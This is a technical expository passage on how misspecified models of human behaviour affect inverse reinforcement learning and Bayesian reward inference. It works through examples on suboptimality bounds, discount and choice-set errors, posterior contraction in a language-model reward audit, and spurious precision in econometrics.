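shortfall(r, d) = (highest return that any policy can reach under r) − r·d.

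The joint feasible set contains every reward r for which shortfall(r, d_k) ≤ ε_k for every demonstrator k, where ε_k is the declared bound.

This model has the advantage of limiting how large the mistakes can be without assuming how they arise. In one of the paper's examples, a good demonstrator almost always takes the better of two options and has a small declared bound, while many poor demonstrators always take the worse option and have a declared bound of 1. No reward on the paper's scale can produce a shortfall above 1, so the poor demonstrators' behaviour doesn't rule out any of these rewards. A maximum-entropy method pools everybody's behaviour, so with enough poor demonstrators it ranks the worse option higher.

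Declaring a bound of 1 is safe but uninformative. Kim and colleagues prove that a new demonstrator removes at least one reward exactly when the new bound, ε′, is below the largest shortfall that the new behaviour has under any remaining reward. To keep every target reward, as their Assumption 3.4 requires, ε′ must also be at least as large as the new demonstrator's shortfall under each of them. A bound that is both informative and safe therefore has to satisfy

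largest shortfall under a target reward ≤ ε′ < largest shortfall under any remaining reward.

Lowering ε′ makes the right-hand inequality easier to satisfy and the left-hand one harder. The shrinkage theorem is about the right-hand inequality and assumes the left-hand one holds.

The paper also offers a simpler test for strict shrinkage. The set is sure to shrink if ε′ is below the share of time that the new demonstrator spends on combinations nobody has visited before, divided by the number of combinations already visited. The share can't exceed 1, so a bound of 0.1 can pass only if earlier demonstrators visited fewer than ten combinations. The paper's grid experiment used a bound of 0.1 with 100 recorded trips per demonstrator, so it must rely on the exact condition instead.

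Very loose bounds are also a problem. One of the paper's recovery guarantees doesn't require any demonstrator to be near-optimal, only that the demonstrators together provide enough coverage. But for each reward to be eliminated, it also requires some demonstrator's shortfall to be just below the declared bound under a reward that makes the best policy optimal. The bounds must therefore be nearly exact, as well as safe, for the guarantee to hold.

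### Lowering a bound that nobody knows

When the bound on how far behaviour falls short of optimal is unknown, Kim and colleagues recommend tightening it gradually, but this can remove the true reward before a false one. Consider a delivery driver who wants to arrive quickly but doesn't know about a new tunnel. Her usual route falls 0.15 short of the best one under her true reward, which counts time. It falls 0.08 short under reward B, which counts tolls, and 0.02 short under reward A, which counts scenery.

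| Declared bound | Rewards that remain | Does the true reward survive? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | A, B and the truth | Yes |
| 0.1 | A and B | No |
| 0.05 | A | No |
| 0.01 | None | No |

At a bound of 0.05, only one reward remains, and the observer wrongly concludes that the driver loves scenery. Lowering the bound removes the rewards with the largest shortfall first, so the last one left is always the one under which her behaviour looks most competent. This would be a sensible way to find her goal if she were close to optimal, but the observer doesn't know whether she is.

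The recommended checks may not catch this. The penalties for violated constraints would not reveal the problem, because reward A satisfies every constraint until the bound drops below 0.02. Validation helps only if it adds new information, and more trips by the same driver would again fit scenery best.

A second driver might expose the mistake. Suppose he knows the tunnel, his declared bound of 0.1 is correct, and he falls short by 0.30 under A, 0.04 under B and 0.05 under the truth. His behaviour rules out A. If the first driver's bound is 0.05, no reward fits both drivers, and the observer knows that something is wrong. If her bound is 0.1, the only reward that fits both drivers is B, which is wrong.

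The same procedure would be safer as a sensitivity analysis. The observer could report the bound at which each reward is ruled out, instead of stopping at one bound. Readers could then see that the scenery explanation depends on the driver's route being within 0.08 of the best possible one, and judge whether that is likely.

### The bound of 0.1 in the experiments

Kim and colleagues used a bound of 0.1 for every demonstrator in both experiments. In the grid, each demonstrator knew one of the 20 shortcuts. They describe these demonstrators as "highly suboptimal" but don't report their true shortfalls. Whether 0.1 is large enough depends on which rewards count as targets.

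Each reward divides a total weight of one among 2,000 combinations of square and action. If a reward spreads its weight thinly, nobody can fall 0.1 short, so the bound cannot exclude it. If a reward puts all its weight on one action at the goal, a trip of T steps earns 0.95^T under the paper's discount factor of 0.95, and a demonstrator who ignored every shortcut would earn about 0.41 on average. If using all 20 shortcuts saved four or five steps on each trip, the average would rise above 0.51 and the bound would exclude this reward.

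The length of the recordings adds another problem. The paper's standard estimate of occupancy counts only the recorded steps, so a 40-step recording leaves out about 13% of the discounted time (0.95^40 ≈ 0.13). Under the reward for one action at the goal, even a perfect demonstrator would appear to fall 0.13 short, so a bound of 0.1 would exclude that reward.

The method nevertheless beat the maximum-entropy baseline in both versions of the grid. In the version where each new demonstrator knew one more shortcut than the last, the average shortfall of the best policy under the recovered reward fell from 0.428 with one demonstrator to 0.002 with twenty, while the baseline's fell from 0.594 to 0.330.

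These scores test whether the best policy is nearly optimal under the recovered reward, which is weaker than testing whether the true reward survived. A reward that gives everything the same score would get zero, the best possible score. The method's selection step avoids that answer, but a low score can still occur when the true reward has been lost.

The language-model experiment used arithmetic questions that take one to five calls to simple tools, such as add or divide. Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the other four. Kim and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on these answers and tested how often it scored a fully correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name.

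| | One demonstrator | Five demonstrators | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible-set method | 0.637 | 0.752 | 0.702 |
| Maximum-entropy baseline | – | – | 0.323 |

The baseline's win rate was below 0.5, the paper's figure for a constant reward, so it had learned to prefer mistakes. It treated frequent behaviour as good behaviour, and most of its training answers contained the word "unknown".

This experiment penalised violations of the bounds instead of forbidding them. A reward that exceeds a demonstrator's bound by x incurs a penalty of x², so an excess of 0.05 adds only 0.0025. A slightly false bound therefore pushes the answer away from the true reward without ruling that reward out, which may be one reason a rough value of 0.1 worked. The test also relied on known correct answers, which an observer trying to discover someone's goal would not have.

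### Harmless and harmful errors in the model

Skalse and Abate asked which false behavioural models still lead to the right reward. Let R* be the true reward, and let g be the rule by which the demonstrator turns a reward into behaviour. The learner assumes another rule, f, and finds a reward R_h such that f(R_h) = g(R*). In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate call f robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

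1. Whatever R* is, every R_h that the learner could return is equivalent to it.
2. If f were the correct model, every reward that fits would also be equivalent to the true one.
3. Every behaviour that g can produce is possible under f.
4. f and g are different.

Under Condition 1, the rewards that fit must include an equivalent of the true one and none that differ from it in a way that matters. Skalse and Abate consider two meanings of "equivalent", that two rewards have the same best policies or that they rank all policies in the same order.

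| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Maximal causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong α |

A wrong β is harmless because it only changes the scale of the reward. An observer who assumed β = 2 for the cyclist would infer a reward gap of 1.1 instead of 2.2, but the canal would still have the higher reward.

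Preserving only the best policies is a weaker result. Suppose three cafés are worth 10, 9 and 0 to a customer who visits the best one 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality will identify the favourite but give the other two equal scores. If the favourite closes, the learned reward doesn't help choose between the café worth 9 and the one worth 0.

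Errors about discounting or the effects of actions are more serious. A discount factor γ sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the situation. For an agent with discount factor γ, these additions cancel along every route, leaving only a term that depends on the starting point, so they don't affect behaviour.

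Now suppose the demonstrator's discount factor is 0.98 and the learner uses 0.99. Adding 0.98Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward wouldn't change the demonstrator's behaviour. But that addition equals 0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which has no effect on behaviour at 0.99, plus a penalty of 0.01Φ(s′), which can change it. If Φ is 1,000 at the bakery and zero elsewhere, the penalty is 10 for each arrival at the bakery. The learner can't tell from the demonstrator's behaviour whether this penalty belongs in the reward. Making the discount error ten times smaller doesn't help, because Φ could be ten times larger.

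A mistake about the effects of actions works similarly. Suppose the canal leads to an open bakery nine times in ten. A reward of 1 for finding it open and 0 for finding it closed has an expected value of 0.9, and so does a reward of 0 for open and 9 for closed. A cyclist who knows the odds would behave the same under both. If the learner believes the bakery is open only eight times in ten, it calculates an expected value of 0.8 for the first reward and 1.8 for the second.

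Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured such errors with a STARC distance that runs from 0 to 1. They proved that none of the three standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5 if the discount factor or the assumed effects of actions are wrong by any amount. Two rewards at a distance of 0.5 are nearly unrelated. This matters in practice because published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

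Skalse and Abate also proved that no continuous behavioural model can guarantee a small error in the inferred preferences when the observed behaviour is slightly off. Under Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, a person who prefers tea to coffee by 0.01 chooses tea 50.25% of the time, and one with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75% of the time. A tiny error in the record could therefore reverse the inferred preference. In their longer treatment of the subject, they acknowledge that the proof concerns only rewards very close to zero, which are unlikely in practice, and suggest excluding rewards below a minimum size. The minimum would have to apply to the differences in reward that affect choices, because adding 100 to the rewards for both drinks makes them large but leaves the person just as close to indifferent.

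These theorems show that a guarantee is missing, but not that a typical inference goes badly wrong. The discount example needs a reward with an enormous hidden Φ, and a learner could exclude such rewards. If only one transition ever earns a reward, for instance, the same policies are best under any discount factor, including a wrong one. Skalse and Abate point out that it is difficult to ensure that the restricted set contains the true reward.

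Their 2023 paper gives a guarantee for restricting the rewards a learner considers. Suppose that the true reward belongs to a set of "likely" rewards with probability 1 − δ, that the learner returns a member of this set whenever one fits, and that the behavioural model is robust within the set. Then the learned reward is equivalent to the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, if 95% of people in some population have rewards with only a few non-zero terms, a learner that looks for such rewards can be right for at least 95% of the population. That figure has to come from knowledge of the population, because the learner may also find such a reward that fits the other 5%, with nothing to indicate that it is wrong.

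### Options that the person never had

A behavioural model also includes an assumption about what else the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also saw the cheaper, larger packet will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

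In the worst case, this mistake moves belief away from the truth. Suppose a person who wants to avoid lava can take only a path with 5 units of it or a path with 6, and she takes the path with 5. A robot assigns equal initial probability to "avoids lava", which scores each unit at −1, and "seeks lava", which scores it at +1, and assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1. If the robot has her options right, its belief in "avoids lava" rises from 50% to 73%. If it assumes instead that she chose among paths with 1, 2 and 5 units, she appears to have picked the path with the most lava, and its belief in "avoids lava" falls to about 1.4%. Under the optimality model, that belief would have fallen to zero.

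Freedman and colleagues tested several versions of the mistake in simulated grids with lava, using 24 cases of each. They measured regret, which here is the loss from acting on a belief formed with the wrong options instead of the right ones. Negative regret means the mistake helped.

| Options the robot assumed | Did the person have the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of the real ones | Yes | 0.04 |
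| All the real ones and more | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some real, some not | Yes | −0.001 |
| All the real ones and more | No | 0.228 |
| Some real, some not | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the mistake often made no difference to what the robot did. The high mean in the last row comes from a few disastrous cases, one with a regret of 24.7. That row is the only one in which the person's choice can be the worst of all the options the robot considers. The first two rows mirror each other because, as Freedman and colleagues prove, swapping the real and assumed options turns a harmful case into an equally helpful one, provided that the person would pick the same option from either set.

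They suggest that a robot should err towards assuming too many options. This makes the disastrous kind of mismatch less likely, but it would not have helped with the peanuts, where the robot's mistake was to include a packet the shopper never noticed. Assuming too many options also led to a regret of 0.666 in a more realistic test, where the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal and the robot assumed she had also considered a path that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. Asking the person what she considered, which they also propose, addresses the mistake more directly.

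More recent work treats this as a general limit on what behaviour can reveal. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel choices, observes that an apparent preference for staying at home may instead reflect childcare, inaccessible transport or a lack of things to do. Choices show what a person values only relative to the options and information they had.

Missing information can make a good decision look like a bad one. A doctor might withhold a drug because of something a patient said that nobody wrote down. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the smallest changes to the recorded observations that would make an expert's actions appear optimal. If a small change is enough, the expert's apparent mistake may be due to information missing from the record. Missing information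 also complicates declared bounds, because a doctor who is within 0.05 of the best possible treatment may seem much further away to someone who has only the notes.

### How much damage small errors usually do

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied the worst case and more ordinary ones. They measured the behavioural model's error as its KL divergence from the person's real behaviour, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The error in the reward was the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters.

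Hong and colleagues' worst-case theorem covers tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, a demonstrator can behave as closely to the model as we like and still produce a squared error in the inferred reward of more than half the largest possible value. The proof changes the demonstrator's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. In the paper's illustration, the demonstrator follows the assumed model unless the reward parameter is below 0.001, when actions in a tiny interval around the observed one become a billion times more likely. An observer who knew this would treat the action as overwhelming evidence that the parameter is near zero. Hong and colleagues think such a demonstrator is unlikely to exist, which seems right.

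They then prove a more hopeful result for models that are strongly log-concave. Roughly, this means that once an action starts to become less attractive as a reward parameter rises, it never becomes more attractive again. In such models,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence,

where c is larger when the evidence favours one parameter value more sharply. Improving the behavioural model therefore tightens the limit on the reward error. The limit applies to the squared error, so halving the error itself takes a fourfold reduction in divergence. The paper also includes a simple navigation problem where the condition fails.

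Hong and colleagues bound the divergence that a wrong discount factor can cause, but the bound can be very loose when people are patient. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99, the bound is 500. By comparison, assuming that somebody picks among five actions at random when he always picks the same one gives a divergence of only 1.6. When the bound is this loose, the theorem is little reassurance, and the experiments matter more.

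In three small grids, Hong and colleagues simulated demonstrators that were too impatient or underestimated the chance of slipping in the wrong direction. Small errors in the behavioural model led to small errors in the inferred reward. The same happened in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The researchers also collected games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. After training a model to imitate these players, the researchers moved the assumed behaviour in steps from near-perfect play towards the imitation. The inferred reward improved as the assumed behaviour came closer to the players' own.

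In all these tasks, though, the unknown part of the reward was a single number, either the value of reaching the goal or the position of the landing pad. The candidate set included the true reward by design, and there could be no hidden Φ. Hong and colleagues also assume that a single reward fits the data best, which Skalse and Abate say is false in most real cases. The two groups' results are therefore compatible. A roughly correct behavioural model can be good enough when the form of the reward is known and only a number is missing, but it may not be when the form is uncertain. The test with human players also moved the assumed model straight towards the right answer, whereas a researcher who adds one plausible bias at a time may not do so.

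Newer work extends the encouraging results to other kinds of demonstrator. Hong and colleagues had already simulated players who were still learning the game and found the same pattern. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) focuses on such demonstrators and notes that earlier methods for imperfect people assume their behaviour stays fixed.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) considers an expert who is slightly mistaken about the objective. It concludes that the learned reward works about as well in new environments as the expert does, apart from the usual error from limited data. This result assumes that the expert acts on the same reward in every environment, that this reward is close to the true one, and that the expert acts on it in the way the model specifies. A person who misjudges gravity in one environment but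 not in another may not meet these assumptions. The theory also doesn't cover experts who never vary their choices, because it uses the randomness in their behaviour to identify the reward.

The same paper confirms that a wrong noise level only rescales the reward, provided the rescaled reward stays within the learner's limit on the size of the weights. Suppose the true weights have length 1, the limit is 1.5, and the expert is twice as consistent as the learner assumes. The reward that would explain the expert's behaviour has length 2, so the limit excludes it. The wrong noise level, which is harmless without a limit, can then change more than the reward's scale.

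## Updating on more evidence under a false model

Bayesian updating starts with a probability for each candidate, called the prior. It multiplies each prior by the probability that the candidate assigned to each new observation, then rescales the products to add up to one, which gives the posterior. A candidate is eliminated only if it assigned zero probability to something that happened, though its posterior can become negligible without reaching zero. Updating can't add candidates either, because a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the observer sees.

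Suppose the cyclist values the canal path and the main road equally, but takes the canal path on 65% of mornings because a sign outside his house points towards it. An observer who hasn't noticed the sign assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 and considers two rewards, each with a prior of 50%. The true reward is equal for both routes, so under the observer's model he would take the canal path on 50% of mornings. The false reward is 1.1 higher for the canal path, so he would take it on 75%. If he takes it on 65 of the first 100 mornings, the odds are about 8 to 1 in favour of the false reward. After 650 canal trips in 1,000 mornings, they are about 1.3 billion to 1.

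The false reward becomes more probable than the true one because its predictions are closer to what the man does. The KL divergence, here the average of log(actual probability ÷ predicted probability), measures the gap between prediction and behavior. It is 0.025 for the false reward and 0.046 for the true one. On average, each morning adds the difference of 0.021 to the log odds against the true reward, so those odds grow exponentially.

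### Convergence to the closest predictions

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied where the posterior ends up when no candidate is true. He called the set of candidates on which it concentrates the "asymptotic carrier". This set contains only the true value when the model is correct, but it may contain several candidates when the model is false. Berk gave an example of the second case in which the posterior never settles on one of them.

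Suppose the cyclist chooses his route by tossing a fair coin, and the observer's two candidates predict the canal on 25% and 75% of mornings. Both are equally wrong. After 100 mornings, a 55 to 45 split is ordinary, but it makes the odds 3^10, or about 59,000 to 1, in favour of the candidate that gives the more common route 75%. The other route can later take the lead, which reverses the odds. The observer is nearly always confident in one candidate, and which one it is depends on chance.

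Usually one candidate is closer to the truth than the rest. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gave conditions under which the posterior collapses onto a single point, without assuming that the model is true. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the theory to problems where the unknown may be a whole curve instead of a few numbers. It shows that the posterior concentrates near the candidate with the smallest KL divergence. How fast it does so depends on how much prior probability lies near that candidate and on how complex the model is. Roughly speaking, the posterior can converge on the wrong answer as fast as it would converge on the right one under a correct model.

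The result depends on what "near" means. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) shows by example that a prior can give positive probability to candidates that predict almost as well as the best one, but none to candidates that are close to it by another standard distance. The posterior then can't settle around the best candidate by that second distance. Ambiguity makes this distinction important for reward inference.

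A false model can also give the right answer to the question that matters. Kleijn and van der Vaart consider regression, which estimates how the average of one quantity depends on another. They show that someone who wrongly assumes normally distributed errors can still recover the true relationship. In that case, the closest candidate has the right curve even though its error distribution is wrong.

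### An omitted feature

Suppose a reader rates answers for clarity, x1, and accuracy, x2, and cares about both equally. The rating is x1 + x2 plus noise with a variance of 0.25. Both features have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.5, because clear answers tend to be accurate ones. An observer records clarity but not accuracy, and fits the model

rating = θ·x1 + noise.

The reader's true weight on clarity is 1, but the estimate of θ tends to 1.5. An answer that is one unit clearer is also half a unit more accurate on average, so its rating is higher by 1 + 0.5. The part of accuracy that clarity doesn't predict has a variance of 0.75. The observer counts it as noise, which brings the total noise variance to 1 and makes the standard error about 1/√n after n ratings.

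| Ratings | Standard error | Typical 95% interval | Contains the true weight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.88 to 2.12 | Yes |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.30 to 1.70 | No |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.48 to 1.52 | No |

With a weak prior, Bayesian intervals are almost the same as these. From about the 16th rating onwards, a typical interval excludes the true weight. The observer with ten ratings has a wider interval than the one with 10,000, but it typically still contains the true weight.

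The best possible coefficient for predicting ratings from clarity alone is 1.5, but it overstates the effect of improving only clarity. If a developer trains a language model to write more clearly without making it more accurate, each unit of clarity raises the rating by 1, a third less than the observer expects.

More checking of the same data may not help. If the features and the noise are normally distributed, the model with θ = 1.5 and a noise variance of 1 exactly predicts the distribution of ratings at each level of clarity. Its KL divergence from the data is zero, so no test that uses only clarity and ratings can detect a flaw in it. The mistake is interpreting θ as the reader's own weight on clarity. To discover this mistake, the observer would have to measure accuracy or change clarity while holding accuracy fixed.

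The interval's width can be wrong as well as its position. *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models* (2023) calls a 95% interval well calibrated if, with enough data, it contains its target 95% of the time, and notes that false models generally lack this property. Here the target is 1.5, the value to which the estimate converges. Suppose the observer knows that the reader's noise has a variance of 0.25 and uses that value in the model. After 100 ratings, the stated standard error is 0.05, but the estimate's actual standard deviation across samples is about 0.10, so the 95% interval contains even 1.5 only about 67% of the time. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) warns that this kind of mismatch can put the actual coverage arbitrarily far from the stated level.

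### Sequential updating in the Alignment Auditor

Bou and colleagues use Bayesian updating to infer what a language model's training rewarded. As in the failure-aware experiments, a toxicity classifier is the known true reward, and each pair ranks the detoxified model's continuation of a prompt above the original model's. Bou and colleagues call the detoxified model the "expert" and the original model the "baseline".

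They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which they take from the language model's internal states and then hold fixed. The prior for every weight is a normal distribution with mean zero. Let x be the features of the expert's continuation minus those of the baseline's. The probability that the expert's continuation is preferred is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−αθ·x)),

where θ is the list of weights and α does the job of β in Boltzmann rationality.

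This formula is better justified here than it usually is for people. The expert was trained to maximize the classifier's reward minus a penalty for drifting from a frozen reference model. With a penalty of strength λ, the ideal expert produces each continuation with a probability proportional to the reference's probability times e^(reward/λ). If the baseline is that reference and someone shuffles the two continuations, the probability that a given one came from the ideal expert follows the formula exactly, with α = 1/λ. The match is only approximate in practice, because real training stops short of the ideal and Bou and colleagues used sampling methods that drop unlikely words.

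The assumption about features is harder to defend. The true reward came from a separate network, and a weighted sum of another model's internal states may not be able to reproduce it. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that linear rewards are restrictive and that weak features can hide the structure of the task. If the true reward is not among the candidates, updating leads to the closest weighted sum, as it did when the observer left out accuracy.

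The exact posterior has no simple formula, so the method fits a normal distribution to it, with a separate mean and variance for each weight. It divides the data into five rounds and uses the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. It measures ambiguity as the logarithm of the determinant of the covariance matrix, which for this distribution is the sum of the logarithms of the variances. A lower value means the plausible weights occupy a smaller volume. The paper treats a steady fall in this number as "concrete evidence" of reduced ambiguity, and any rise as a sign of conflicting data or a misspecified reward.

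### Contraction whatever the labels are

If the fitting procedure has converged, the number falls in every round, even when the labels are random. This happens because of the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the loss bends as a weight changes.

A pair adds −log p to the loss if the label favours the first output, and −log(1 − p) if it favours the second. These two losses slope in opposite directions, so the labels determine which way the weights move. But their curvature is the same. For weight j, it is

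α² × x_j² × p(1 − p),

which is never negative and doesn't mention the label.

The fitted variance depends on this curvature. Setting the derivative of the fitting objective with respect to the variance to zero gives

1/(new variance of weight j) = 1/(old variance) + α² × (sum over pairs of x_j² × average p(1 − p)),

where the average runs over the fitted distribution of the weights. The last term is positive unless every pair has identical values for feature j. So each new variance is smaller than the old one, and their logarithms add up to a lower total.

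The labels affect how far the variance falls, but not in the way an auditor might hope. Suppose a single weight has a prior variance of 1, α = 1, and there are 100 pairs in which the first output is always higher by 1 on the only feature.

| Labels that favour the first output | Fitted weight | Fitted variance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | 3.4 | 0.23 |
| 90 of 100 | 2.0 | 0.09 |
| 50 of 100 | 0.0 | 0.04 |

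The variance falls most when the labels are evenly split, because p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half. By this measure, labels from coin flips reduce ambiguity more than labels from a perfectly consistent expert. This makes sense if the model is true, as the calculation assumes, because evenly split labels then narrow the weight to values near zero.

True and false models therefore both produce contraction, so observing it doesn't help tell them apart. The absence of expansion isn't evidence for the model either, since a converged fit never expands. If the number did rise in practice, the likely cause would be an optimizer that had not finished.

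### From −196 to −897 at similar accuracy

Bou and colleagues compared a single round of inference with five sequential rounds on Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. F1 and AUC again measure classification, this time of single texts. The calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

| Measure | Single round | Five rounds |
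|---|---|---|
| Log-determinant | −196 | −897 |
| Accuracy on pairs | 0.760 | 0.752 |
| F1 on single texts | 0.736 | 0.751 |
| AUC on single texts | 0.795 | 0.832 |
| Calibration error on single texts | 0.102 | 0.094 |

The paper concludes that sequential updates "effectively eliminate non-identifiability" even though the two methods are almost equally accurate. The change in the log-determinant corresponds to a reduction in volume by a factor of about 10^152, but that volume has many dimensions. The internal states of Llama-3.2-1B contain 2,048 numbers, and if each has its own weight, the typical standard deviation of a weight fell by only about 16%.

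It is also unclear why splitting the data should help, because exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive in one batch or five. If the single round included all the pairs, the extra contraction came from the approximation or the longer fitting. If it included only a fifth of them, the extra contraction came from having more data, and the curvature formula predicts this contraction whether or not the model is true.

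The number of weights also complicates comparisons between models. The log-determinant on the toxicity task was −897 for Llama-3.2-1B and −1285 for Llama-3.1-8B. The paper interprets the larger model's lower value as a sign that its reward is more identifiable. But the larger model has 4,096 numbers in each internal state. With one weight for each, its average log variance is −0.31, compared with −0.44 for the smaller model, so the larger model's typical weight is less certain.

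### Evidence about the true reward

The paper's better evidence comes from checks against the classifier. The reward inferred for Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUC of 0.916 on single texts, compared with 0.832 for the smaller model. On a second task, where the true reward was a model of helpfulness, the AUC was only 0.70 for both sizes. The posterior contracted steadily over the five rounds on that task too, so a user who looked only at contraction would have no reason to trust one reward more than the other, even though their AUCs differed clearly.

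Calibration is weaker evidence that the inferred objective is right. The observer who left out accuracy would make perfectly calibrated predictions but put the wrong weight on clarity. Bou and colleagues also use Platt scaling, which adjusts the predicted probabilities to fit labelled data, so some of the calibration may come from that adjustment.

Their calibration figures for pairs are also inconsistent. They report a Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, of 0.053. The squared difference for a wrong prediction is at least 0.25, so an accuracy of 0.752 implies a Brier score of at least 0.062. The two figures must use different pairs or different definitions of a correct answer.

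Retraining gives the most practical evidence. When the researchers trained the baseline with the reward from the first round, it learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from rounds two to five, it wrote coherent text, and toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward. This suggests that the later rewards were better for training. But the retraining used only the mean of the posterior, so the improvement must have come from better average weights and not from the smaller spread around them.

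The variances can help flag unfamiliar inputs. When the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into outputs, the variance of the reward separated these outputs from clean ones with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, while the toxicity classifier's own score did little better than chance. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.989 between this variance and an output's distance from the training data, and argues that the variance therefore reflects genuine ambiguity about the reward. But much of that correlation follows from the formulas, since both quantities grow with the squares of the features, and it would probably appear with random labels too. An auditor can use high variance to identify outputs that the data provide little information about, but cannot conclude from low variance that the reward is right.

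### False bounds and spurious precision

Econometricians have studied a similar problem with inequality constraints, which remove values from a set instead of lowering their probability. Suppose the true value is 2, and valid assumptions place it between 1 and 5. A researcher adds a false assumption that raises the lower bound to 4.8. The set shrinks from a width of 4 to 0.2, and every value left in it is at least 2.8 from the truth. Even with unlimited data on these two bounds, the researcher would still estimate them as 4.8 and 5.

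If the false assumption had raised the lower bound to 5.2, above the upper bound of 5, no value could satisfy both bounds, and enough data would expose the mistake. With limited data, the mistake could still go unnoticed. Suppose the researcher allows for sampling error by extending each bound outwards by 1.64 standard errors, and the estimates are exactly 5.2 and 5.

| Standard error of each bound | Reported interval | Width |
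|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.38 to 5.82 | 1.44 |
| 0.1 | 5.04 to 5.16 | 0.13 |
| 0.05 | Empty | – |

The interval is narrowest, and so looks most precise, shortly before it becomes empty. *Misspecified Moment Inequality Models* (Andrews and Kwon, 2024) calls this spurious precision and shows that standard confidence sets suffer from it when no value satisfies all the true constraints. It also shows that specification tests, which are meant to detect a false model, have little power against a range of false models, so passing one is not good evidence that the constraints are right.

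Stoye (2020), in *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters*, explains why a specification test can't help the researcher when there is one upper and one lower bound. The best standard test only checks whether the interval is empty, so it would pass 5.04 to 5.16. Stoye took up the problem because the estimated bounds crossed in an experimental study by de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth.

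Stoye's remedy combines the usual interval with a second one around a weighted average of the two bounds. With standard errors of 0.1 and independent estimates, the average is 5.1 and the combined interval runs from 4.96 to 5.24. This interval is about twice as wide as before and can never be empty. But when the model is false, its target is the pseudo-true value, the value that violates the estimated constraints least. In the example, the pseudo-true value is 5.1, while the true value is 2. Stoye acknowledges that the pseudo-true value may have no clear practical meaning.

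Andrews and Kwon also provide valid inference for a pseudo-true value and new diagnostics for misspecification. These help prevent overstating what the data show about the chosen constraints, but they don't recover a true value that a false constraint has excluded. The same applies to the margins in failure-aware IRL, which are also inequality constraints. Relaxing the constraints can help expose a conflict, but *Discordant Relaxations of Misspecified Models* shows that two relaxed versions of a refuted model can produce sets that don't overlap.

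### Choosing which facts to match

Under a false model, the answer also depends on which features of the data the researcher chooses to match. Suppose a researcher models bus waiting times as exponentially distributed, with many short waits and a few very long ones, and only the mean is unknown. In fact, every wait is 10 minutes. Matching the average wait gives a mean of 10 minutes, matching the median gives 14.4, and matching the average squared wait gives 7.1. If the model were true, all three methods would agree in a large sample.

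Economists call such summaries moments. In *The Incredible Flexibility of Moment Matching*, Andrews and Sanders (2026) prove that, under certain regularity conditions, a researcher who knows the distribution of the data can pick any parameter value and then choose moments that only that value matches. This is possible only if the model is false.

The construction starts from any summary f(x) and a target value of the parameter. Let L(x) be the true probability of x divided by its probability under the model at the target, and let D be the true average of f minus the model's average of f at the target. The researcher replaces f with

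g(x) = f(x) − (D/χ²) × (L(x) − 1),

where χ² is the true average of L(x) − 1 and measures how far the target model is from the truth. In the real data, the subtracted term has an average of exactly D. Under the target model, its average is zero. The two averages of g are therefore equal, and the target appears to fit. Other parameter values may fit g as well, so the researcher adds a finite number of similar summaries until only the target remains.

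Andrews and Sanders tried this on scanner data with a model of how firms that sell several products set prices. The model has two unknowns, the number of products per firm and a threshold for changing prices. Even with ordinary moments, such as quantiles and averages of powers of the price changes, estimates of the number of products ranged from fewer than two to more than twelve, and estimates of the threshold varied tenfold. In these estimates, more products went together with a higher threshold. The engineered moments broke that pattern and produced estimates close to each of 12 targets.

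The contrived estimates still looked precise. Their standard errors for the number of products were 0.2% to 39% larger (median 9.7%) than those of maximum likelihood, the most precise standard method if the model is true. For the threshold, the median increase was 17.2% and the largest was 214%. The loss of precision is large only when the model's error closely resembles a small change in its parameters. A researcher who picks moments after seeing the sample can often obtain a chosen estimate with the same standard errors as maximum likelihood.

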